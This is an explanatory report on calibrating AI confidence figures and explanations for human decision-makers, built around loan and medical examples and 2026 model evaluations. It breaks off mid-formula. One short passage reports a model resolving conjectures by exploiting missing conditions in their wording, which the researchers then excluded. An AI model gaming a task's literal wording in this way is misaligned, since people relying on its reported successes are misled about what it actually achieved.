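# Confidence calibration and explainability requirements for AI recommendations used in human decision-making

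## What a confidence label promises the person who acts on it

An advisory output is an AI system's recommendation, score or ranking that a person should weigh before deciding. For example, a bank's model recommends approving a loan, and a loan officer decides whether to approve it. A hospital's model estimates the chance that a tumour is malignant, and a surgeon chooses the operation. The officer and the surgeon are the decision-makers, and the applicant and the patient are the affected persons.

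AI recommendations often come with a confidence label, either a percentage or a word such as "high", and some explanation of the reasons. The label is usually based on the model's raw confidence, which is its own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, before any correction against results. Calibration means that such estimates match actual results. If a model gives many answers 80% confidence and about 80% of them turn out right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 65% turn out right, it is overconfident at that level.

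The label therefore describes a group of cases. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that return a probability for each option on a list, Brom and Weigang (2026) stress that calibration gives no information about any single answer. An officer who reads "80%" on an application can learn that about one in five such applicants will default, but not whether this one will. A word like "high" is weaker still, because it has no definite meaning until someone has written down which frequency it stands for.

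### How often, and why

An explanation gives the reasons for a system's answer, whereas confidence indicates how often such answers are right. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Usage is not quite settled. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a design guidebook, lists confidence displays among the types of explanation, but notes that they show how certain the model is rather than why or how it reached its result.

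A decision-maker may need both the confidence figure and the reason for a recommendation. Suppose the model recommends approving a loan at 85% confidence, mainly because the applicant has a steady salary, and the officer knows that the employer is about to close. The stated reason shows the officer that this knowledge matters, which the 85% figure alone would not. Google PAIR notes more generally that people who know which data a model uses can notice when they hold an important fact that it lacks. But although a steady salary is a sensible reason to lend, it doesn't tell the officer whether loans recommended on that basis are repaid nine times in ten or six times in ten.

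High confidence is also poor evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones. Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, since either can be right when the other is wrong. Brom and Weigang measured how confidence relates to an explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether it names what actually produced the output. They ranked the words of each input by their importance to the model's decision, deleted them in that order, and recorded how quickly the probability of the chosen option fell. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on. The correlation between confidence and faithfulness never exceeded 0.38 in either direction.

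### A thousand loans

In this invented example, a bank has made 1,000 loans of the same size and knows whether each was repaid. Its model recommended approving all of them. A recommendation was right if the borrower repaid, so the model's raw confidence is its estimate of the chance of repayment. The model gave only four different confidence values across the 1,000 loans.

| Raw confidence | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Share repaid |
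|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 60 | 85% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 72% |

The model is overconfident in every row, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Its figures add up to 830 expected repayments, but 720 borrowers repaid. Whether this gap does harm depends on how the officer uses the figure.

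### The break-even probability

Say that a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit, a default costs it 3, and a refusal leaves it where it was. If *p* is the chance of repayment, approving a loan yields on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero when *p* is above 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. This is the break-even probability, the chance of being right above which acting on the recommendation pays on average. In general it equals the cost of acting wrongly, divided by the sum of that cost and the gain forgone by wrongly holding back. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the same rule: if acting wrongly costs four times as much as wrongly holding back, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

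The break-even point depends only on the stakes, not on the model, and it can lie anywhere on the probability scale. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3. The umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25. The two losses are the same size as in the loan example, but the threshold is at the other end of the scale because the larger loss now comes from failing to act. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), surgeons choosing between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour often use a threshold of 10% for the probability of malignancy, which means accepting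 up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour that gets one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two competent people can reasonably act differently on the same true probability.

The stakes are easy to miscalculate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, pointed out that refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both cases must have the same value (zero, in the loan example). Someone who records a gain of 1 for approving a good borrower and a loss of 1 for refusing one has counted the same profit twice, and the break-even probability would then come out at 0.60.

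If a lender gains 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, it breaks even when the probability of repayment is 0.75. For loans with a raw confidence of 0.85, the officer expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = +0.40 per loan and approves them. But only 70% are repaid, so the actual result is 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 per loan.

| Raw confidence | Expected result per loan | Actual result per loan | Actual result for the row |
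|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +160 |
| 0.85 | +0.40 | −0.20 | −60 |
| 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −120 |
| 0.55 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −100 |

An officer who takes the raw figures at face value approves the top two rows, a total of 700 loans, and expects to earn 440 but earns 100. An officer who knows the true shares approves only the top row and earns 160. The raw figure in the top row is also 10 points too high, but approving those loans is still the right decision. The loss comes from the second row, where the raw figure and the true frequency are on opposite sides of 0.75. The main reason to calibrate scores before people act on them is that a threshold derived from costs reliably gives the right decision only if the number compared with it is a real frequency. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a score is calibrated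 and the decision-maker has no other information, the best rule is to treat the score as the true probability and act when it is above the break-even point.

As Höltgen makes explicit, this holds only if the figures are calibrated within each set of cases that carry the same stakes. Suppose 100 of the 400 loans in the top row were ten times as large as the others and only 70% of them were repaid, while 90% of the other 300 were repaid. The row would still show 340 repayments out of 400, so the "85%" label would still be true. But the small loans would earn 180 and the large ones would lose 200, so an officer who approved the whole row would lose 20.

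### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting recommendations that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting recommendations that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats over-reliance as a behavior, and notes that people can also over-rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. An officer who distrusts the model but approves its recommendations to get through forty files is still relying on it.

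In the loan example, the officer who believes the raw figures accepts 150 wrong recommendations and rejects 170 right ones, making 320 errors. The officer who uses the true shares accepts 60 wrong ones and rejects 380 right ones, making 440 errors. The second officer still earns more, because a default loses three times as much as a repaid loan earns, so comparing the officers by error count alone would be misleading.

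Neither officer could bring the count to zero with these labels. Appropriate reliance, in the definition Raees and Papangelis adopt, is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. All the loans in a row of the table carry the same figure, so the officer needs other information to tell them apart, such as the model's reasons or the officer's own knowledge of the applicant. A corrected figure also has to change what people do, and calibration alone barely did so in the experiments in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025).

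### Why calibration alone is not enough

If the bank replaced its model with one that attaches 72% to every loan, the new model would be perfectly calibrated on the past data, since 720 of the 1,000 loans were repaid. But the officer could not use it to choose between loans. Because 72% is below the 0.75 cutoff, the officer would refuse them all, and the bank would earn nothing instead of the 160 it could have earned by approving the top row. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses a constant forecast like this to show that calibration alone does not make a predictor useful.

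The constant forecast lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their exact values. One way to measure discrimination is to draw pairs of loans at random, one repaid and one defaulted, and count how often the repaid loan had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The bank's original model scores about 66% on this measure, and the constant forecast scores 50%, the same as chance.

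Discrimination depends only on the order of the figures. If the bank replaces 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 with 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, the model becomes calibrated on these loans and its discrimination stays at 66%. Van Calster and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. Discrimination would not change, but the model would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

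*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models in use for predicting ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their scores for discrimination, the pairwise measure, were nearly equal at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher score overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would select 110. Someone who chose by discrimination alone would pick the model that leads to overtreatment.

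The two faults also need different repairs. A bank can use past results to correct 0.85 to 0.70, but it needs a better model or more information about the applicants to identify which 90 of the 300 borrowers will default.

A system's confidence figures can be useful for ranking problems even when they are far too high as probabilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each before trying. For the 87 conjectures that survived an audit of the list, the average probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved 9, or 10.3%. Still, a solved problem had a higher figure than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.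 The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these figures to choose which problem to give the model first, but would be badly misled by reading any of them as a chance of success.

Raw confidence is sometimes less inflated than this. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found most models from June 2026 overconfident, one of them by 29 points, but the confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. In that audit, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident where the evidence was buried.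 The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol and its Ultra version was roughly 0, 16 and 51 points on three kinds of task, so a bank cannot use somebody else's test to decide how much to correct the confidence figures for its loans.

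## Getting a confidence figure out of the model

A confidence figure is the probability of some event, so whoever builds a label has to choose the event before choosing a method. In the loan example, the model recommended approval every time, so it was right exactly when the borrower repaid. The choice of event matters more once the model also recommends refusals. The break-even probability is 0.75, so refusing an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying is the better decision. But if a refusal counts as right only when the applicant would have defaulted, this recommendation has a confidence of 40%, and an officer would probably take that as a reason to overrule it. Giving the probability of the outcome itself ("60% chance of repayment") avoids this problem, though someone still has to decide whether a loan repaid in full but four months late counts as repaid.

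*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) separates two events when a language model checks computer code: the program works, and the model's verdict on the program is right. If the model rejects a broken program, its verdict is right even though the program doesn't work. On one benchmark, 80% of the programs written by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, passed their tests, but the model accepted only 45% of them. A confidence figure there would need a note on which event it covers. A doctor faces a similar choice, since "the diagnosis is correct" and "the patient follows the advice without coming to harm" are different events with different probabilities.

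The wording of the event can also change the count. When Khaitan and colleagues tested the model on open conjectures, it settled two further conjectures by exploiting the lack of conditions missing from the written versions. The researchers excluded both because they wanted the probability of solving the problem mathematicians had meant to pose.

### Where the figure can come from

**Classifier output.** A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers. It computes a score for each one, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two answers, only the difference between the scores matters. If "repaid" scores 1.73 more than "defaulted" for a loan applicant, softmax gives a repayment probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−1.73) = 0.85. Getting this figure requires no extra computation, but the developer needs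 past cases with known outcomes to train the classifier. The main weakness is that the probability depends on the scale of the scores. If further training doubled every score difference, 0.85 would become 0.97, even though the ranking of applicants would stay the same and none of them would be more likely to repay.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the answer is one word from a short list, this works much like a classifier. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen word by the total for all permitted words. If "approve" has 0.60 and "refuse" has 0.15, with the other 0.25 spread over words that are not answers, the confidence in approval is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. On a set of yes/no questions, this step raised the discrimination (AUROC) of a small Gemma 3 model from 0.46 to 0.79,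 but it made almost no difference for another model, GLM-4. AUROC is the usual name for the pairwise measure applied to the loans earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. Xie and colleagues instead let the model answer, then ask it whether its answer is correct, allowing only Yes or No. They calculate confidence by dividing the probability of Yes by the combined probability of Yes and No.

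Both versions need access to the token probabilities, which some providers withhold. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable ones from DeepSeek's models or from OpenAI's o3. They also ran into a problem with models that reason in writing. When the written reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the probability of writing C next is inflated whether or not C is right.

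The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, which works with any model. But the answers tend to be coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five 91% of the time, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so 61% of the time. For the three models where the two could be compared, stated percentages were often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

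A model's confidence figure also depends on how it is asked for. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers, either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher for answers presented as the model's own, depending on the form of the question. Presenting answers as the user's also improved calibration. But the researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which are wrong, so almost anything that lowered these overconfident models' confidence would have improved measured calibration.

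**Agreement among repeated samples.** Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the most common answer appears. If 8 of 10 runs recommend approving a loan, agreement is 80%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but each run takes as much compute as the first. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets 100% agreement. The 80% measures how often the model gave the same answer, and the share of such borrowers who repay may be very different.

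In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared two measures of confidence, agreement among sampled answers and the percentage the model states, for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The figures below are AUROC.

| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
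| Stated percentage, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both signals | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two runs with both signals beat eight runs with either one, so a builder with a limited budget should combine the signals before adding more runs. The humanities column includes business and law, which obscures a weaker result on legal questions, where a single stated percentage scored only 0.574. Del and colleagues measured only ranking because neither signal is on a reliable probability scale. The average of the two isn't either, so it needs correcting against past results before anyone reads it as a percentage.

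**A predictor trained on internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A developer can record them for past cases and train a small predictor, usually called a probe, to estimate from them whether the answer will be right. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe using only the activations from just before the model began to write predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether its code would pass the tests, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

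This method requires access to the model's internals and cases with known outcomes, and it can fail when the cases change. Campos and colleagues trained probes to predict whether gpt-oss's verdicts on code were right. On competition-style programming problems, the probe reached 0.83, against 0.57 for token probabilities. On practical tasks that use software libraries, it fell to 0.48, about the level of chance. Changing the programming language lowered the average less, from 0.77 to 0.67. The probe's advantage over token probabilities also depends on what is being predicted. For predicting whether a program works, the token probabilities of another model, Qwen3-Coder, reached 0.82 on the competition problems, and the probe reached 0.84. A bank that trained a probe on personal loans would have to test it again before using it on mortgages.

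### Why raw figures run high

Small neural networks in the early 2000s were typically well calibrated, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks typically were not. The paper compared an old 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on the same image-recognition task. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern one was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

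Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to the penalty used in training, which is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can therefore keep lowering the penalty by raising the probabilities, but the network's accuracy on new images doesn't justify the extra confidence. During part of one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images got worse, because the network's probabilities were becoming less reliable. Guo and colleagues also linked overconfidence to deeper and wider networks and to weaker regularization (limits on how closely a network fits its training data), but did not claim to have shown causation.

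Newer networks are not always worse calibrated than older ones. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the latest image classifiers of that time were among the best calibrated. Size and amount of training didn't fully explain the differences between models, and they pointed to network design as a major factor.

For language models, Xie and colleagues put the blame on the kind of training. A model first learns by maximizing likelihood, meaning the probability it gives to the text in its training data. Suppose 70 of 100 similar training cases end with "repaid" and 30 with "defaulted". The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "repaid" a probability of 0.70, so the training favors a calibrated figure. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, rewards good outputs instead. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong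 one earns 0, and the model answers "repaid" with probability *q*, its average reward is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which is highest at *q* = 1. The reward pushes the model towards certainty on evidence that supports only 70%. Xie and colleagues argue that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers has a similar effect. The networks that Guo and colleagues studied had learned by likelihood and were overconfident anyway, so likelihood training is no guarantee. It favors true frequencies only as long as the network hasn't started to fit the particular examples in its training data.

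The experimental evidence for this account is weaker than the theory. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, in three ways on the same data. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3.4 points after likelihood training, 13.5 after reinforcement learning and 11.7 after preference training. The ECE was 16.3 before the experiment, because Alibaba had already finished training the model with reinforcement learning. Both reward-based methods therefore reduced the gap slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The result is good evidence that likelihood training can repair calibration, at least on the kinds of task it covers, but it doesn't directly show that reward-based training harms calibration.

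Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide more direct evidence of damage to calibration. They compared six open models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 6 points to 19, and to 22 when they also used the usual chat format, while accuracy rose by about 5 points in all. This training typically combines likelihood training with reward-based training, so the comparison doesn't show which of them raised the error.

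A single overall figure for a model's overconfidence depends partly on how hard the test was. Michael and colleagues found that 11 models gave 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely. In one test, they asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the chance that the guess would fall within a certain number of years. They took the true chances from official US life tables. For the narrowest margin, one year either way, the models gave 34% and the true figure was about 10%. For 20 years either way, they gave 81% and the true figure was 92%. The models' confidence rose too little as the questions got easier, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

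### What the 2026 tests found

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a percentage confidence with every answer. The questions were divided equally among physical situations, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better.

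Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, with expected calibration errors (ECE) of 7 and 9 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, with an ECE of 34 points. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 83% of its answers right against 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, but its ECE was larger.

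Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that. For example, a model that was right 69% of the time and stated 69% for every question would score about 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also right 69% of the time, scored close to that, at 0.213. Flash-Lite is a clearer failure, because it was right on 55% of the questions and scored worse than the roughly 0.25 it would have got by stating 55% every time.

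The November 2026 study of open conjectures by Khaitan and colleagues found that stated confidence was much worse calibrated. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra stated an average 62% chance of solving a problem but solved only 10% of them, and its ECE was 51 points. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Its AUROC was still 0.714, because AUROC depends only on how the stated figures rank the problems, and that ranking was fairly good.

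| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In every row, the share of problems solved is far below the stated chance, but it mostly rises with the stated chance up to 89%. The exact AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems. The design probably also adds to the overconfidence, since the model chose the problems for their high estimates, which tends to favor ones whose chances it overestimated.

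*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) found the opposite combination in a closely related model. Lee gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer: a male aged 17, a female aged 28 or a male aged 45. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer. Lee ran 1,081 sessions under various conditions. The first two columns of figures below come from the plain version of the task, where guessing would get a third right. The last column shows the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the task.

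| Model | Right | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 had no detectable relationship, and the other three models had higher confidence on wrong answers than on right ones. Sending those three models' low-confidence answers to a human checker and trusting the rest would give the checker too many of the right answers and too few of the wrong ones.

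GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy here, but its confidence figures did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the conjectures, its Ultra version was 51 points too confident but still ranked the problems usefully. Testing one of these properties on one task is therefore a poor guide to the other property, or to other tasks. Lee's result is also narrow because it rests on only three texts. A model that confidently misreads one of them repeatedly across sessions will produce a negative correlation, however informative its confidence is elsewhere.

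Lee also asked the models to explain their choices, but only after revealing the right answers at the end of a session. The explanations therefore could not affect the answers or confidence figures, and the study did not test whether explaining first would help. The results do show that a good explanation afterwards is not a sign of a reliable model. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and highest confidence in the plain version. A hint before the answer was more useful to some models. A sentence about how writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

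### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewards for right answers encourage overconfidence, developers can add a reward for good confidence figures. A method called RLCR does this with the formula

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 0.9 but only −0.04 at 0.2. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. A right answer also never earns less than a wrong one, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly with low confidence.

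Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested RLCR and four similar methods by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. RLCR cut the model's ECE from 34 points to 14 on mathematics benchmarks, but only from 47 to 31 on other kinds of questions.

The researchers trace part of the remaining error to the confidence figures the model gives before this training starts. The three models they examined gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures the model produces, and its effect on each figure is proportional to how often that figure comes up, so the model hardly learns to use low ones. After RLCR training, moving from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one lowered accuracy by 39% but average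 confidence by less than 10%.

Their remedy is a round of likelihood training beforehand. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. They then train on equal numbers of examples at each target value, so that the model learns to give low figures as well as high ones. With this extra stage, RLCR's ECE fell to 9 points on mathematics and 18 on other questions. All five methods scored between 17 and 19 points on the other questions, so a bank could not assume that a model trained this way would give usable percentages for loans. The bank also could not apply this training to a model it can only reach through a provider's interface.

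Wang and colleagues also trained the model to give its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number. On mathematics, with the extra stage included, these labels had an ECE of 16 points and an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 9 points and 0.86 for percentages in steps of one. Asking the model for a number and converting it to a level is therefore probably a better way to get a three-level label.

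## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

A reliability diagram is the usual way to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. It plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of cases that have the same confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

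The bank's 1,000 loans give four points, all below the diagonal. Some could be there by chance, since even a true repayment rate of 55% won't produce exactly 55 repayments in every 100 loans. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) therefore adds consistency bands, the ranges in which the points would usually fall if the stated figures were true. Software can compute them by simulating the outcomes many times. For groups this large, a formula gives nearly the same bands. With *n* loans at confidence *c*, about 90% of observed repayment rates would fall within 1.645 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*) of *c*.

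| Stated confidence | Loans | Share repaid | 90% band | Gap | Share of loans × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 85% | 93–97% | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 70% | 82–88% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 60% | 65–75% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50% | 47–63% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

At 0.55 the share repaid is inside the band, so 100 loans are too few to show that the model is overconfident there. The other three points are well outside their bands.

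The last column adds up to the expected calibration error (ECE):

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of each gap, so a reviewer needs the reliability diagram to see that the model is too confident in every row.

### How grouping changes the result

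The loans have only four confidence values, but many classifiers give almost every case a slightly different one. Evaluators then have to group the cases into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

Wide bins can hide errors because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose another model gives 0.60 to 500 borrowers, of whom 70% repay, and 0.90 to another 500, of whom 80% repay. Its confidence is 10 points too low for the first group and 10 points too high for the second, so its ECE is 10 points when each group has its own bin. But with a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence is 0.75 and 75% of borrowers repay, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this kind of hidden error. The bank's original model would still have an ECE of 11 points with all its loans in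 one bin, because its gaps all have the same sign.

Narrow bins have a different problem, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes as a trade-off between bias and variance. With few cases in each bin, chance produces gaps even when the model is calibrated. If every loan had its own bin, the share repaid in each would be either 0% or 100%, so a loan with a correctly predicted 85% chance of repayment would show a gap of 15 or 85 points.

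The choice of bins can change measured calibration enough to alter a reviewer's opinion of a model. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and got three drastically different pictures. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice knowledge questions. For the same answers and confidence figures, the ECE was 8.2 points with 10 bins, 9.5 with 15 and 10.2 with 20, but 5.1 with 10 bins holding equal numbers of answers.

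The choice of bins matters especially for language models because they give so few distinct confidence values. Across the six main models that Dai and Wang tested, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies on a 0-to-100 scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. For such a model, a reviewer can avoid arbitrary bins by treating each common value as its own group, as in the loan table.

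For figures that really are continuous, Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to set the bins. Their method assumes that the true frequency never falls as the stated confidence rises. It sorts the cases by confidence and merges neighboring groups whenever the more confident group has a lower share of right answers, until no such pair remains. The four loan groups would stay as they are, because their rates already rise (50%, 60%, 70% and 85%). In the earlier table of open conjectures, the model solved 3 of the 8 problems rated at 80–89% and did not solve the one problem rated higher, so the method would merge those two rows into one, with 3 of 9 solved.

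No choice of bins solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can reliably recover the true squared calibration error from a limited sample without assumptions about how frequency varies with confidence. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning rule, and two models' ECEs are comparable only under the same rule. The developer should also choose the rule before looking at the results.

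### Why a useless forecast can have a perfect ECE

The constant forecast of 72% has an ECE of exactly zero on these 1,000 loans, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives a starker example, set in a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 100% before 99% of rainy days and 0% before 99% of dry ones. On the remaining days, the second forecaster says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. Only the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but anyone relying on the second would do at least as well in every possible decision.

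A developer could even improve the measured ECE by discarding information. Suppose the bank corrected its four figures to 85%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and these were exactly the true chances. In a fresh batch of 1,000 loans, random variation would still shift each row's share a little, and the ECE would average about 2.2 points. A constant forecast of 72% would average only about 1.1 points, because a single large group has less sampling noise than four smaller ones. The constant forecast would therefore usually look better calibrated than the corrected figures, even though it is no use to the officer.

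*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE is not the only measure that can reward misreporting. On every calibration measure known before this paper, replacing all of a model's confidence figures with their average never makes the score worse. The paper introduces a measure that removes the incentive to misreport. It splits the confidence scale in two, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals, and averages the result over all possible split points. No report scores better on average than the true probabilities. But the measure still assesses only calibration, so the constant 72% would also have an error close to zero in a large sample.

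### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score penalizes lost information as well as miscalibration. A loan with a predicted repayment probability of 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 if the borrower repays and 0.95² = 0.9025 if the borrower defaults. The top row has 340 repayments and 60 defaults, so its average score is 0.1375. The average over all 1,000 loans is 0.200.

A decomposition that goes back to Murphy (1973) splits this number into three parts. If *w* is a row's share of the loans, *c* its stated confidence, *r* its share repaid and *b* the overall share repaid, then

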